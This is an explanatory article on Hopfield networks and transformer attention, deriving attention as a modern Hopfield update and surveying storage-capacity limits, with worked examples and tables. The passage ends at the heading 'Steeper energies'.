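# Modern Hopfield networks and transformer attention: how the number of stored patterns relates to model size

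## What are an associative memory and an attention layer?

An associative memory stores a set of patterns and returns a whole pattern when given part of it or a damaged copy. The best-known mathematical model of one is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Later versions, called modern Hopfield networks or dense associative memories, can hold many more patterns. One of them recalls patterns using a formula that also appears in the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, where it is called attention. Some people use this match to explain why larger language models have more skills, reasoning that a bigger model is a bigger memory. Whether that follows depends on what each system stores and where.

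### Recall by content

Ordinary computer memory works by address, so a program requests the contents of a numbered location. An associative memory works by content and retrieves a stored item when given part of it. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave the example of a stored reference to a 1941 article by H. A. Kramers and G. H. Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve the entire entry, and an ideal memory would also cope with the misspelt "Vannier, (1941)". *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) includes both lookup by content and error correction in its definition, and gives the example of a picture of a strawberry that brings back the smell and taste even when the picture is distorted.

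A pattern is a list of $d$ numbers, or a vector of dimension $d$. For example, a black-and-white image of 100 pixels becomes a pattern with $d = 100$ if +1 stands for a black pixel and −1 for a white one. The memory stores $M$ patterns.

### The classical Hopfield network

The classical network has $d$ units, one for each number in a pattern. Each unit is either +1 or −1, and the list of their values, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_d)$, is the state of the network. (Hopfield mostly used 0 and 1, and noted that the two versions are equivalent with suitable thresholds.) Every pair of units has a weight $W_{ij}$, a number that determines how strongly the two push each other toward the same value (if it is positive) or opposite values (if it is negative).

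The weights come from the patterns by the Hebb rule, which takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb and his idea that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. With $x^{\mu}$ for pattern number $\mu$, the rule is

$$W_{ij} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{M} x_i^{\mu} x_j^{\mu}, \qquad W_{ii} = 0.$$

Each pattern adds 1 to the weight between two units if they have the same value in that pattern and subtracts 1 if they have different values. No unit connects to itself, and the weight from $i$ to $j$ equals the weight from $j$ to $i$, so a network of $d$ units has $d(d-1)/2$ distinct weights. The network stores whatever it retains of the $M$ patterns in these shared weights rather than in separate copies, so adding a pattern changes the values of the weights but not their number.

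Recall begins with the units set to the cue, the partial or noisy pattern. The network then updates one unit at a time. The unit adds up the values of all the others, each multiplied by the weight between them,

$$h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} W_{ij} s_j,$$

and takes the sign of the total: +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative, no change if it is zero. The process stops when no unit would change any more.

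That it does stop follows from the energy, a single number that belongs to each state of the network:

$$E(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij} s_i s_j.$$

The energy is quadratic, since each term multiplies the values of two units, and it is low when most pairs are in the relation their weight favours. The terms that involve unit $i$ add up to $-s_i h_i$. The update gives $s_i$ the same sign as $h_i$, which brings this sum to its lowest possible value, $-|h_i|$. If the unit flips, the energy falls by $2|h_i|$. Since there are only $2^d$ states and every flip lowers the energy, the network must end in a local minimum, a state whose energy no single flip can lower. Krotov and colleagues compare the process to a ball rolling downhill until it rests in a valley. The argument depends on symmetric weights and on updating one unit at a time. Pham (2026) points out in *Memorization and Generalization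 in Generative Models* that the network can oscillate instead of settling if all units update at once.

### One recall by hand

For example, suppose a network of four units stores a single pattern, (+1, +1, −1, −1). Units 1 and 2 have the same value in this pattern, and so do units 3 and 4, so the Hebb rule gives those two pairs a weight of +1. The other four pairs get −1. Flipping unit 2 gives (+1, −1, −1, −1), which serves as the cue.

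| Unit | Value in the cue | Input from the other three units | Value after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 + 1 + 1 = +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 + 1 + 1 = +3 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | −1 |

Only unit 2 changes, so the network reaches the stored pattern whatever the order of the updates. The cue has energy 0 because three pairs of units satisfy their weights and three violate them. In the stored pattern, all six pairs satisfy their weights, so the energy is −6. The drop of 6 is twice the input of +3 to unit 2, as expected.

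A pattern's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which recall ends at that pattern. Here, the pattern itself and the four states with one wrong unit lead to the pattern, so its basin contains five of the sixteen states. The mirror image (−1, −1, +1, +1) was not stored, but it produces the same weights, so it is also a minimum and has its own basin of five states. From the remaining six states, which have two wrong units each, the outcome depends on which unit updates first.

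When a network stores several patterns, they share the same weights, so each can disturb the recall of the others. If the network is at a stored pattern, the input to each unit contains a term of size $d - 1$ that favours the correct value, plus contributions from the other patterns that may favour either value. These contributions are called interference. Hopfield tested a network of 30 units with five random patterns. When the cue differed from the nearest memory in at most five units, the network recalled that memory more than 90% of the time. When it differed in 12 units, the network did so about 20% of the time. From random starting states, roughly 85% of runs ended in one of the memories, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

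Modern Hopfield networks attack interference through the energy. Up to a constant, the classical energy equals

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{\mu=1}^{M} (x^{\mu} \cdot s)^2,$$

where the dot product $x^{\mu} \cdot s$, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how well the state agrees with pattern $\mu$. A modern network replaces the square with a steeper function, such as a higher power or an exponential. The best-matching pattern then dominates the sum and the others disturb it less. There is a price, which is that the patterns no longer fold together into one table of pairwise weights.

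### One attention head

Attention comes from a different line of work. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a model for machine translation built around attention. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, which has 512 numbers in the paper's base model. An attention head is the component that moves information from one token's vector to another's.

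The head has three trained matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. It multiplies the vector $t_j$ of each token by all three and so obtains three new vectors:

$$q_j = t_j W_Q, \qquad k_j = t_j W_K, \qquad v_j = t_j W_V.$$

The head compares the query $q_j$ with the keys and passes on the values. In the base model, each query, key and value vector has 64 numbers. For attention, $d$ means the dimension of a key in one head, not the 512 dimensions of the full token vector.

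To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with every key it may look at, and divides each result by $\sqrt{d}$. Vaswani and colleagues include the division because the dot product of a query and a key has variance $d$ if their entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Without it, the scores would tend to be large when $d$ is large, and they suspected that large scores make the gradients in the next step too small to learn from.

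That next step is the softmax. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the average of the values under these weights. For all queries at once, with the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices, the formula is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V.$$

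Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose scores, after division by $\sqrt{d}$, are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is a blend of the three values, mostly the first. If every score were three times as large, the weights would be about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00, and the output would be close to a copy of the first value. The factor that multiplies the dot products before the softmax is the inverse temperature, $\beta$. Standard attention has $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$, and a larger $\beta$ puts more of the weight on the token with the highest score.

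Each attention layer in the base model runs eight such heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs. When the model generates text, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it.

A feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), follows the attention layer. It multiplies each token's vector separately by a trained matrix that expands it from 512 to 2,048 numbers, sets the negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second trained matrix that reduces it to 512. It doesn't compare tokens, so its output for each token depends only on that token's vector and the trained weights.

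An attention head resembles an associative memory in that the query corresponds to the cue and the keys to the stored patterns. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer et al., 2020) gives an energy function whose update rule is the attention formula.

### Parameters and context

A parameter is a number fixed by training, such as an entry of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ or a feed-forward matrix. Parameters stay the same from prompt to prompt, but keys and values change because the head computes them from the context, the tokens that the model is currently processing. The blog post *An Energy-Based Perspective on Attention Mechanisms in Transformers* calls what attention stores "context-dependent patterns".

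If a long prompt contains the sentence "The code for the side door is 4417" and, several pages later, a question about the code, attention can fetch the answer only because the earlier sentence has left keys and values to search. If the question is instead about the capital of France and the prompt does not mention Paris, the answer has to come from the trained weights.

The two stores also differ in size, and they grow for different reasons. One head in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues has three matrices of 512 by 64 entries, or 98,304 parameters. A prompt of 10 tokens gives that head 1,280 numbers in keys and values, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives it 128,000. The parameter count is the same for both prompts, and so is $d$, which is 64. The dimension of a pattern, the amount of numbers needed to hold the patterns, and the number of trained parameters in the model are therefore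 three separate quantities. A designer can add millions of parameters by adding layers while keeping $d$ at 64.

A classical Hopfield network uses the Hebb rule to store patterns in its weights. A transformer can hold information both in its weights and in the vectors it computes from its input. Krotov and colleagues describe a related model, the Energy Transformer, that combines the two in one block. Its attention part computes keys from the tokens, and a second part, the counterpart of the feed-forward layer, has a list of memories that are trained weights. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* makes a comparable distinction between working memory, which a system can rewrite quickly, and the memory that learning leaves in a network's weight matrix.

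*Modern Hopfield Networks and Attention for Immune Repertoire Classification* (2020), a companion to the paper by Ramsauer and colleagues, states that a modern Hopfield network or a transformer's attention mechanism "can store and retrieve exponentially many patterns". The number of patterns grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. Language models have also gained abilities as their makers gave them more parameters. Together, these facts raise the question of whether a model with more parameters stores more patterns, and whether that gives it more skills.

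## In what sense is attention a Hopfield network update?

An attention head computes one update of a modern Hopfield network if its keys are the stored patterns, its query is the state, and its values are a linear function of its keys. Kawata and Suzuki (2026), in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, describe attention more briefly as "formally equivalent to Hopfield-style associative updates". The theorems on storage capacity are about the Hopfield network, so they apply to a transformer only to the extent that its attention heads meet these conditions.

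### From the energy to the attention formula

Training by gradient descent needs quantities that vary smoothly, so in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* Ramsauer and colleagues let the entries of the state $s$ and of the patterns $x^1, \dots, x^M$ be any real numbers and not only +1 or −1. Their energy is

$$E(s) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{\mu=1}^{M} \exp(\beta\, x^{\mu} \cdot s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s \cdot s + \text{constant}.$$

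The first term is the negative of log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. For large $\beta$, log-sum-exp is close to the largest of the similarities $x^{\mu} \cdot s$, so the energy is low when the state agrees well with at least one pattern. Without the second term, half the squared length of the state, the energy would fall without limit as the state grew longer. The constant depends only on $\beta$ and the patterns, and it keeps the energy from going below zero.

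The low points of the energy are among the states where its gradient is zero. The gradient of log-sum-exp is an average of the patterns with the weights

$$p_{\mu} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, x^{\mu} \cdot s)}{\sum_{\nu} \exp(\beta\, x^{\nu} \cdot s)},$$

which are the softmax of the similarities multiplied by $\beta$. The gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2} s \cdot s$ is $s$ itself. The gradient of the whole energy is therefore $s - \sum_{\mu} p_{\mu} x^{\mu}$, and it is zero when the state equals the weighted average of the patterns. This equation has no direct solution because the weights depend on the state. The network instead computes the weights from its current state and moves to the average they give:

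$$s^{\text{new}} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{M} p_{\mu} x^{\mu}.$$

This move never raises the energy. The negative log-sum-exp term curves downward everywhere, so it lies on or below the plane that touches it at the current state. Replacing the term with that plane turns the energy into a bowl whose lowest point is the weighted average. The bowl touches the true energy at the current state and lies on or above it everywhere else, so jumping to the bottom of the bowl lowers the true energy by at least half the squared length of the jump. This method is known as the concave-convex procedure. Ramsauer and colleagues use it to prove that repeated updates approach states where the gradient is zero, which are local minima or saddle points. The update is also a step of gradient descent with step size 1, since subtracting the gradient from $s$ leaves the weighted average.

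To get attention, write the token vectors as the rows of a matrix $T$. The stored patterns are the keys, $K = T W_K$, and the states are the queries, $Q = T W_Q$. With $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$, the update for all queries at once is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) K.$$

The result is an average of keys, whereas attention returns an average of values. Ramsauer and colleagues therefore multiply the result by one more matrix, $U$, which gives the attention formula if the values are $V = KU$.

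A transformer instead trains a separate matrix $W_V$ and sets $V = T W_V$. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, $U$ would have 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, while $W_V$ has 512 × 64 = 32,768. A value can therefore carry information about a token that is missing from its key. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) states the exact match only for a single head whose projection matrices are all the identity, so that queries, keys and values are the raw vectors.

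The derivation doesn't require the stored patterns to come from a prompt. Ramsauer and colleagues also built a layer whose stored patterns are fixed, as either training examples or learned weights, and another with a learned query and stored patterns taken from the input. Self-attention in a language model takes both the queries and the stored patterns from the context.

### One update with three patterns

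Suppose a network stores three patterns with $d = 2$: A = (0.8, 0.6), B = (0.8, −0.6) and C = (−1, 0). All three have length 1, and A and B are closer to each other than either is to C. The cue is (0.6, 0.8). Its dot products with A, B and C are 0.96, 0 and −0.6, so A is the best match. How close the updated state is to A depends on $\beta$.

| β | Softmax weights on A, B and C | State after one update | State after many updates |
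|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | (0.24, 0.02) | (0.22, 0.00) |
| 2 | 0.84, 0.12, 0.04 | (0.73, 0.43) | (0.74, 0.00) |
| 10 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.80, 0.60) |

The last column gives the fixed point, the state that a further update leaves unchanged. With $\beta = 10$, the network recalls A in one update. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are nearly equal, and the state settles close to (0.2, 0), the average of all three patterns. Every other cue leads to the same state, so the network can no longer retrieve individual patterns.

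With $\beta = 2$, the first update puts most of the weight on A, but further updates move the state to a point near (0.8, 0), halfway between A and B. Ramsauer and colleagues call such an average over a group of similar patterns a metastable state. The energy, without the constant, falls from −0.55 at the cue to −0.65 after one update and −0.68 at the end. A cue near C ends at (−0.84, 0) with the same $\beta$, so one network can blend A and B while keeping C separate.

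C differs from A and B in its separation, which Ramsauer and colleagues define as the dot product of a pattern with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. C has a separation of 1.8, while A and B each have 0.72. A pattern has its own fixed point when $\beta$ times its separation is large enough.

The lengths of the vectors also affect how sharp the softmax is. Doubling the lengths of the state and all the patterns makes every dot product four times as large, which has the same effect on the softmax as multiplying $\beta$ by four. A head with $d = 64$ has a fixed $\beta$ of 0.125, but training can still make the head sharp or diffuse by changing $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

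### What the heads of trained transformers do

Ramsauer and colleagues used these regimes to describe the heads of BERT, a 2018 transformer that reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in missing words. For each set of softmax weights, they counted the smallest number of tokens, $k$, whose weights add up to at least 0.90. In the example above, $k$ after the first update is 3, 2 and 1 for the three values of $\beta$. They took the median of $k$ for each head over many passages and sorted the heads into four classes, with thresholds at one half, one eighth and one thirty-second of the 512 tokens.

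| Median k, out of 512 tokens | Regime | Where such heads are common |
|---|---|---|
| More than 256 | Average over most or all patterns | First layers |
| 65 to 256 | Average over a large group | Layers 3 to 5 |
| 17 to 64 | Average over a medium group | Last layers |
| 16 or fewer | Average over a small group, or a single pattern | Layers 6 to 8 |

Most heads averaged over groups of tokens. Ramsauer and colleagues hypothesize that the medium-sized groups in the last layers gather the information that the task requires. The heads in the first layers spread their weight so widely that exactly which tokens they weighted most seemed to matter little. Ramsauer and colleagues propose replacing these heads with a smaller component that averages over positions with bell-shaped weights and ignores the content of the tokens. It needs 1,024 trained parameters per head to set the weights for 512 tokens,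 compared with 98,304 in the $W_Q$ and $W_K$ of a BERT head.

Ramsauer and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT model for 1.45 million steps and tracked $k$ throughout. After about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, many heads in the middle layers narrowed to small groups of patterns, just as the model's error dropped sharply, and then hardly changed. They left open whether the narrowing is useful or a side effect that might do harm.

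The counts describe how widely a head averages, but they are weaker evidence that it recalls stored patterns. The narrowest class covers one to sixteen tokens, so it does not separate recall of a single pattern from a blend of several. Also, $k$ comes from a single softmax, and the weights from one update do not show where repeated updates, which a transformer never performs, would end. With $\beta = 2$ in the example, the weights after one update favour A by seven to one, yet the fixed point is an equal blend of A and B.

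### One step instead of many

A Hopfield network normally repeats its update until the state stops changing, whereas an attention head applies it once. Ramsauer and colleagues reply that one update is usually enough when patterns are well separated. They prove that after one update the remaining distance to the fixed point shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. The fixed point itself is also close to the pattern. If $R$ is the length of the longest pattern and both the cue and the fixed point are within $1/(2\beta R)$ of pattern $x^{\mu}$, whose separation is $\Delta_{\mu}$, then the distance between the pattern and its fixed point is at most

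$$2e\,(M-1)\,R\,\exp(-\beta \Delta_{\mu}).$$

For pattern A with $\beta = 10$, this bound is about 0.008, and the actual distance is about 0.001. With $\beta = 2$, the formula gives about 2.6, more than the distance between any two points on the circle that holds the patterns. The guarantee is strong for sharp heads with distinct keys but weak for heads that average over dozens or hundreds of tokens, which are common in BERT.

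Even in the favourable case, the result is only close to the stored pattern, because the softmax gives every pattern some positive weight. Santos and colleagues replace the softmax with functions that can set small weights to exactly zero. One of them, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold from all the scores and sets any negative results to zero. With sparsemax, a pattern is an exact fixed point if its separation is at least $1/\beta$. Pattern A meets this condition with $\beta = 2$, since its separation of 0.72 is more than $1/\beta = 0.5$. A sparsemax network would return A exactly after one update from the same cue, so the blend of A and B results from the softmax as well as the patterns.

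A different reply is that exact recall may be the wrong goal for attention. In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) trained a single attention layer to remove the noise from a vector, given a prompt of clean vectors from the same source followed by the noisy one. The noisy vector's clean original was not in the prompt, so returning the nearest stored vector would generally be wrong. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is an average over possible originals, each weighted by its probability given the noisy vector. If all the clean vectors have the same length and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, those weights are a softmax with $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$. Smart and colleagues prove that attention with this $\beta$ approaches the best estimate as the number of clean vectors in the prompt grows.

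Training produced nearly the same solution. The experiments used vectors of 16 numbers, with 500 clean vectors per prompt drawn from flat subspaces, spheres or clusters. In each case the trained matrices were close to a multiple of the identity, so the layer compared and averaged the raw vectors, and its error came close to the theoretical minimum. For the clusters, the trained $\beta$ was about 5.1, whereas the idealised theory for very tight clusters gives 10.

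A layer of this form takes exactly one gradient step on a slightly rescaled version of the log-sum-exp energy, with the clean vectors as stored patterns and the noisy one as the starting state. Taking only one step is an advantage in this task because more steps can make the estimate worse. In one example with points on a circle, repeated updates carried the state to a distant minimum that no longer depended on the noisy vector, which destroyed the information the layer was meant to use. Storage capacity does not measure what makes the layer succeed here, since it counts patterns that a network can return individually. Smart and colleagues leave open whether transformers with many layers perform several such steps on harder tasks.

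### Residual connections, heads and feed-forward layers

The Hopfield update replaces the old state with a weighted average. In a transformer, a residual connection adds the output of each attention layer to the token's existing vector. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, show that an energy can also account for this addition. They drop the term $\tfrac{1}{2} s \cdot s$ and keep only the log-sum-exp, summed over the heads. One gradient step on this energy then adds the weighted average to the state. For the step to equal an attention layer, each head must use one matrix for both its keys and its values, and another for both its queries and the projection that returns its output to the token vector.

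Without the squared-length term, the energy curves downward everywhere, so it has no minima near the stored patterns where a state could settle, unless something else, such as a normalisation step, limits the length of the state. The layer still lowers this energy, but a storage capacity defined by counting minima does not apply.

Xu and colleagues find a similar result for gated feed-forward layers, a variant common in current language models, if the same matrix both expands the token vector and reduces it again. Their language models of around a hundred million parameters trained stably with these shared matrices and could match ordinary models of the same design, so sharing may do little harm to performance at that size. However, most transformers do not share these matrices. Many also use rotary position encodings, which complicate the energy because they make the comparison of a query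 and a key depend on both positions. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a different position scheme.

### Stored patterns that change from layer to layer

A Hopfield network keeps the same stored patterns from one update to the next, whereas a deep transformer changes them between successive applications of attention. In self-attention, each layer rewrites the vectors of all the tokens, and the next layer computes new keys from them with its own $W_K$. Successive layers therefore correspond to updates of Hopfield networks with different stored patterns. The original transformer, a translation model, is a partial exception because some of its layers attend to a fixed encoding of the source sentence, but each of these layers still applies a different $W_K$ to it.

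Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, designed a model whose energy falls even when the keys change. It applies one block repeatedly instead of stacking different layers. Its energy sums a log-sum-exp term over all tokens, so it covers the whole set of tokens rather than a single query. Each token serves both as a query and as a key for the other tokens, so the gradient with respect to a token has two parts. One is ordinary attention, with values that depend on the keys and the query matrix. The other, which has no counterpart in a standard transformer, moves the token's key toward the queries that attend to it. Without this second part, repeated updates would not be guaranteed to lower the energy.

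The rest of the block also has to be compatible with the energy function. The module with trained memories uses the same matrix to map into and out of its hidden units, and it runs in parallel with attention instead of after it. Hoover and colleagues choose a compatible form of layer normalisation and prove that the block's total energy never increases.

The model was trained on photographs with half of the image patches hidden. In the first steps, attention carried general structure from the visible patches to the hidden ones, and in later steps the trained memories sharpened the result. The model restored textures such as fur well but sometimes got the overall layout wrong, leaving a dog with one eye, for instance. It also achieved the best results on seven of eight benchmarks for classifying graphs. The additional part of the gradient roughly doubles the arithmetic in attention. *Dense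 Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025) uses the same energy function in a design for analog electronics.

The Energy Transformer is evidence that an entire model can be a Hopfield network and still be useful. Hoover and colleagues had to change nearly every component of the transformer to obtain an energy function, so their result is not evidence that ordinary transformers are Hopfield networks. They note that there is no reason to expect an ordinary transformer to settle at a fixed point, even if all its layers shared the same weights.

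Pham, a co-author of that work, proposes instead that an associative memory should be defined by its basins of attraction, not by an energy function. Basins can form in networks with asymmetric weights, which have no energy function. Pham trained language models that generate text by repeatedly correcting a corrupted version of it, and found that they restore damaged training sentences as an associative memory would. This broader definition includes more systems, but it gives up the energy function from which Ramsauer and colleagues derive their capacity theorem.

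### Attention as sparse distributed memory

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) derives a formula like attention from a memory model other than the Hopfield network, which Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. Kanerva's model has many storage locations, each with a fixed address of $d$ bits. A pattern consists of an address and a pointer, which is the content to return. To write a pattern, the memory adds the pointer to every location whose address differs from the pattern's address in at most a set number of bits, called the radius. To read, it averages the contents of all locations within the same radius of the query.

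A pattern contributes to the result in proportion to the number of locations within reach of both its address and the query. Bricken and Pehlevan show that this overlap shrinks almost exponentially as the two addresses move apart, as long as the patterns are fairly close to the query. Dividing by the total turns the overlaps into approximate softmax weights. A smaller radius makes the overlap shrink faster and so corresponds to a larger $\beta$. For 64-bit addresses and up to 1,024 patterns, they calculate that the memory can store the most patterns with a radius of 5 bits and tolerate the most noise in the query with a radius of 15.

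The approximation requires vectors of equal length and a suitable $\beta$. Bricken and Pehlevan report that the 2019 language model GPT-2 meets these conditions. Their account handles values that differ from keys better than the Hopfield derivation does, because it separates addresses and pointers from the start and so needs no additional matrix. But it only approximates the softmax, while the Hopfield update gives it exactly.

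The two accounts are compatible, since Bricken and Pehlevan regard sparse distributed memory as a generalisation of Hopfield networks. But both lead to nearly the same formula, so the formula alone is not enough to identify the kind of memory behind it. Bricken and Pehlevan even assume a storage location at each of the $2^{64}$ possible addresses in their calculation for attention. An actual head has no such table and holds only as many patterns as there are tokens it can attend to.

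## What counts as storing a pattern, and how many did earlier networks hold?

Storage capacity is the largest number of patterns that a network can recall, so it depends on what counts as recall. For a classical Hopfield network with $d = 1{,}000$, published limits range from 36 patterns to 2,000. The limits differ in whether the result may contain a few wrong bits (entries with the wrong sign), whether the network must recall every pattern or just a typical one, whether it must repair a damaged cue, and whether its weights come from the Hebb rule or from the best possible choice. Nearly all of the limits assume random patterns, whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability.

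### Signal and noise

The basic calculation starts the network at a stored pattern and works out how likely a unit is to flip. Kleinfeld (2005), in *Storage Capacity in Associative Networks for (Near) Perfect Recall*, sets it out for the Hebb rule. If the state is pattern 1, the input to unit $i$, divided by $d$, is

$$\frac{h_i}{d} = \frac{d-1}{d}\, x_i^{1} + \frac{1}{d} \sum_{\mu=2}^{M} \sum_{j \neq i} x_i^{\mu} x_j^{\mu} x_j^{1}.$$

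The first term is the signal, with a size close to 1. The second is the interference, which acts as noise. It adds up $(M-1)(d-1)$ products, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its average is zero and its variance is $(M-1)(d-1)/d^2$, or about $M/d$.

With many units and patterns, the noise is approximately Gaussian. The unit flips if the noise is larger than the signal and has the opposite sign, which happens with probability

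$$P \approx \sqrt{\frac{M}{2\pi d}}\; e^{-d/2M}$$

when $M$ is much smaller than $d$. The exponential makes errors rise steeply. In a network of 1,000 units, the average number of unstable units per pattern is about 0.004 with 50 patterns, 0.8 with 100 and 13 with 200.

### A few wrong bits or none

In his original estimate, Hopfield accepted about 0.4% wrong bits and arrived at a capacity of about $0.14d$, as Stojnic (2024) recounts in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*. The Gaussian calculation gives the same capacity.

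This estimate covers only the first update. Units that flip add to the noise on the others, which may then flip too. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated where this process ends when $d$ is very large. They used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets. Below about $0.138d$ patterns, there is a stable state close to each pattern. At this limit, about 1.5% of the state's bits are wrong, roughly four times as many as the first update alone would produce. Above the limit, the network loses nearly all its patterns at once.

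When a network stores more than about $0.051d$ patterns, its lowest-energy states resemble none of them. The states near the patterns are still local minima with high energy barriers around them, so a good enough cue can still reach these states.

Recall without any errors has a lower limit. A typical pattern is stable in all its $d$ units only if $d \times P$ is small. This requires $e^{-d/2M}$ to be less than about $1/d$, and therefore

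$$M < \frac{d}{2 \ln d}.$$

If every pattern has to be stable, all $M \times d$ bits must be correct. Since $M$ is nearly proportional to $d$, the exponential must now be less than about $1/d^2$, which halves the limit to $d/(4 \ln d)$. McEliece, Posner and colleagues proved both limits in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987). For $d = 1{,}000$, the limits are 72 and 36 patterns. With 72 patterns, about one in ten still has a wrong bit, while with 36 the expected number of wrong bits across all patterns is 0.003.

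In the 1980s, these results seemed to conflict with Hopfield's simulations, which suggested a capacity proportional to $d$. Amit and colleagues resolved the conflict by showing that a tiny fraction of wrong bits can still be a large number. In a network of a million units, for example, 0.1% is 1,000 wrong bits per pattern. The more useful limit depends on the application. *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017) rejects the $0.138d$ definition as too coarse for a memory that should lose as little as possible.

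### Stable patterns and basins of attraction

A pattern can be stable and still be useless as a memory if the network cannot reach it from a damaged copy. If a fraction $\rho$ of the cue's bits are wrong, the signal falls from 1 to $1 - 2\rho$ while the noise stays the same. To restore the balance, $M$ must shrink by a factor of $(1-2\rho)^2$. The limit for recalling every pattern exactly then becomes

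$$M < (1-2\rho)^2\, \frac{d}{4 \ln d}.$$

For $d = 1{,}000$, this allows 23 patterns if 10% of the cue is wrong and 9 if 25% is wrong. The reduction applies when a single pass over the units has to correct every error, since later passes can fix those the first one leaves.

How many errors a network can repair also depends on whether they are random. Random errors tend to cancel in the input to each unit, but an adversary could flip the units that most affect one particular unit. Komlos and Paturi (1988), in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model*, proved that a network with fewer than $d/(4 \ln d)$ patterns can repair any set of errors in up to $0.024d$ units. With 1,000 units, that is 24 errors in the worst possible places. Such a network can usually repair far more errors if they are random.

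Even the $0.138d$ limit depends on how a basin is defined. Amit and colleagues required a local minimum near the pattern. A stricter definition also requires every state at some small distance from the pattern to have a higher energy than the pattern. Stojnic calculates limits of about $0.138d$ for the first definition and $0.130d$ for the second. Earlier rigorous proofs had guaranteed only $0.113d$ and $0.08d$.

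Counting stable states would give very different numbers. Hillar (2014), in *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks*, notes that a classical network with random weights has about $1.22^d$ of them, or around $10^{86}$ for $d = 1{,}000$. Nobody chose these states, so they are no use for storing a given list of patterns. Hillar also discusses classical networks in which every permutation of a set of items is a stable state, but more than a third of these permutations can't be recovered reliably after even a vanishingly small amount of noise. A network with a quadratic energy can therefore have exponentially many stable states, but this doesn't give it exponential capacity for arbitrary patterns.

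### The best possible weights

The Hebb rule is simple, but it stores fewer patterns than the network could hold. Krotov and Hopfield (2016) point out in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* that a rule that compensates for correlations between the stored patterns raises the capacity from $0.14d$ to $d$. In 1987, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated that up to $2d$ random patterns could be stable with the best possible weights.

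The reason is that each unit acts as a linear classifier. For a pattern to be stable, the weighted sum of the other units must have the same sign as unit $i$ has in that pattern. The weights into unit $i$ must therefore sort the $M$ patterns correctly into two groups. Thomas Cover had analysed this problem in 1965. For patterns in general position, the share of all possible sortings that $d$ weights can produce equals the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $M-1$ tosses of a fair coin. With $d = 1{,}000$, this share is about 99% for 1,900 patterns, 50% for 2,000 and 1.5% for 2,100. The drop becomes sharper as $d$ grows, which produces a definite limit at $2d$. Every unit in a network must sort the patterns correctly, so the limit for the whole network is slightly lower when $d$ is finite.

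Gardner's bound assumes two lenient conditions. The weights into each unit can be chosen separately, so they need not be symmetric and the network need not have an energy function. The patterns also need only be stable. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, explain that a larger basin requires each weighted sum to have the correct sign by some margin. Increasing this margin reduces the number of patterns the network can store.

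Krauth and Mézard studied weights that can only be +1 or −1. The best such weights can store about $0.83d$ patterns, whereas keeping only the signs of the Hebb weights gives about $0.1d$. Capacity therefore also depends on the precision of the weights.

| Criterion | Weights | Limit for large d | Patterns for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pattern exactly stable | Hebb rule | d/(4 ln d) | 36 |
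| A typical pattern exactly stable | Hebb rule | d/(2 ln d) | 72 |
| Stable state near each pattern, with an energy barrier above the pattern | Hebb rule | 0.130d | 130 |
| Stable state near each pattern, up to 1.5% wrong bits | Hebb rule | 0.138d | 138 |
| Patterns stable | Best weights of +1 or −1 | 0.83d | 830 |
| Patterns stable | Best weights of any size | 2d | 2,000 |

Under the Hebb rule, the choice of criterion alone changes the number of stored patterns by a factor of almost four. Using the best weights raises this number by another factor of 14 or more. For random patterns, however, the limit is still proportional to $d$, because the network still combines its inputs in a weighted sum. Exceeding that limit requires a different energy function.

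### Steeper energies

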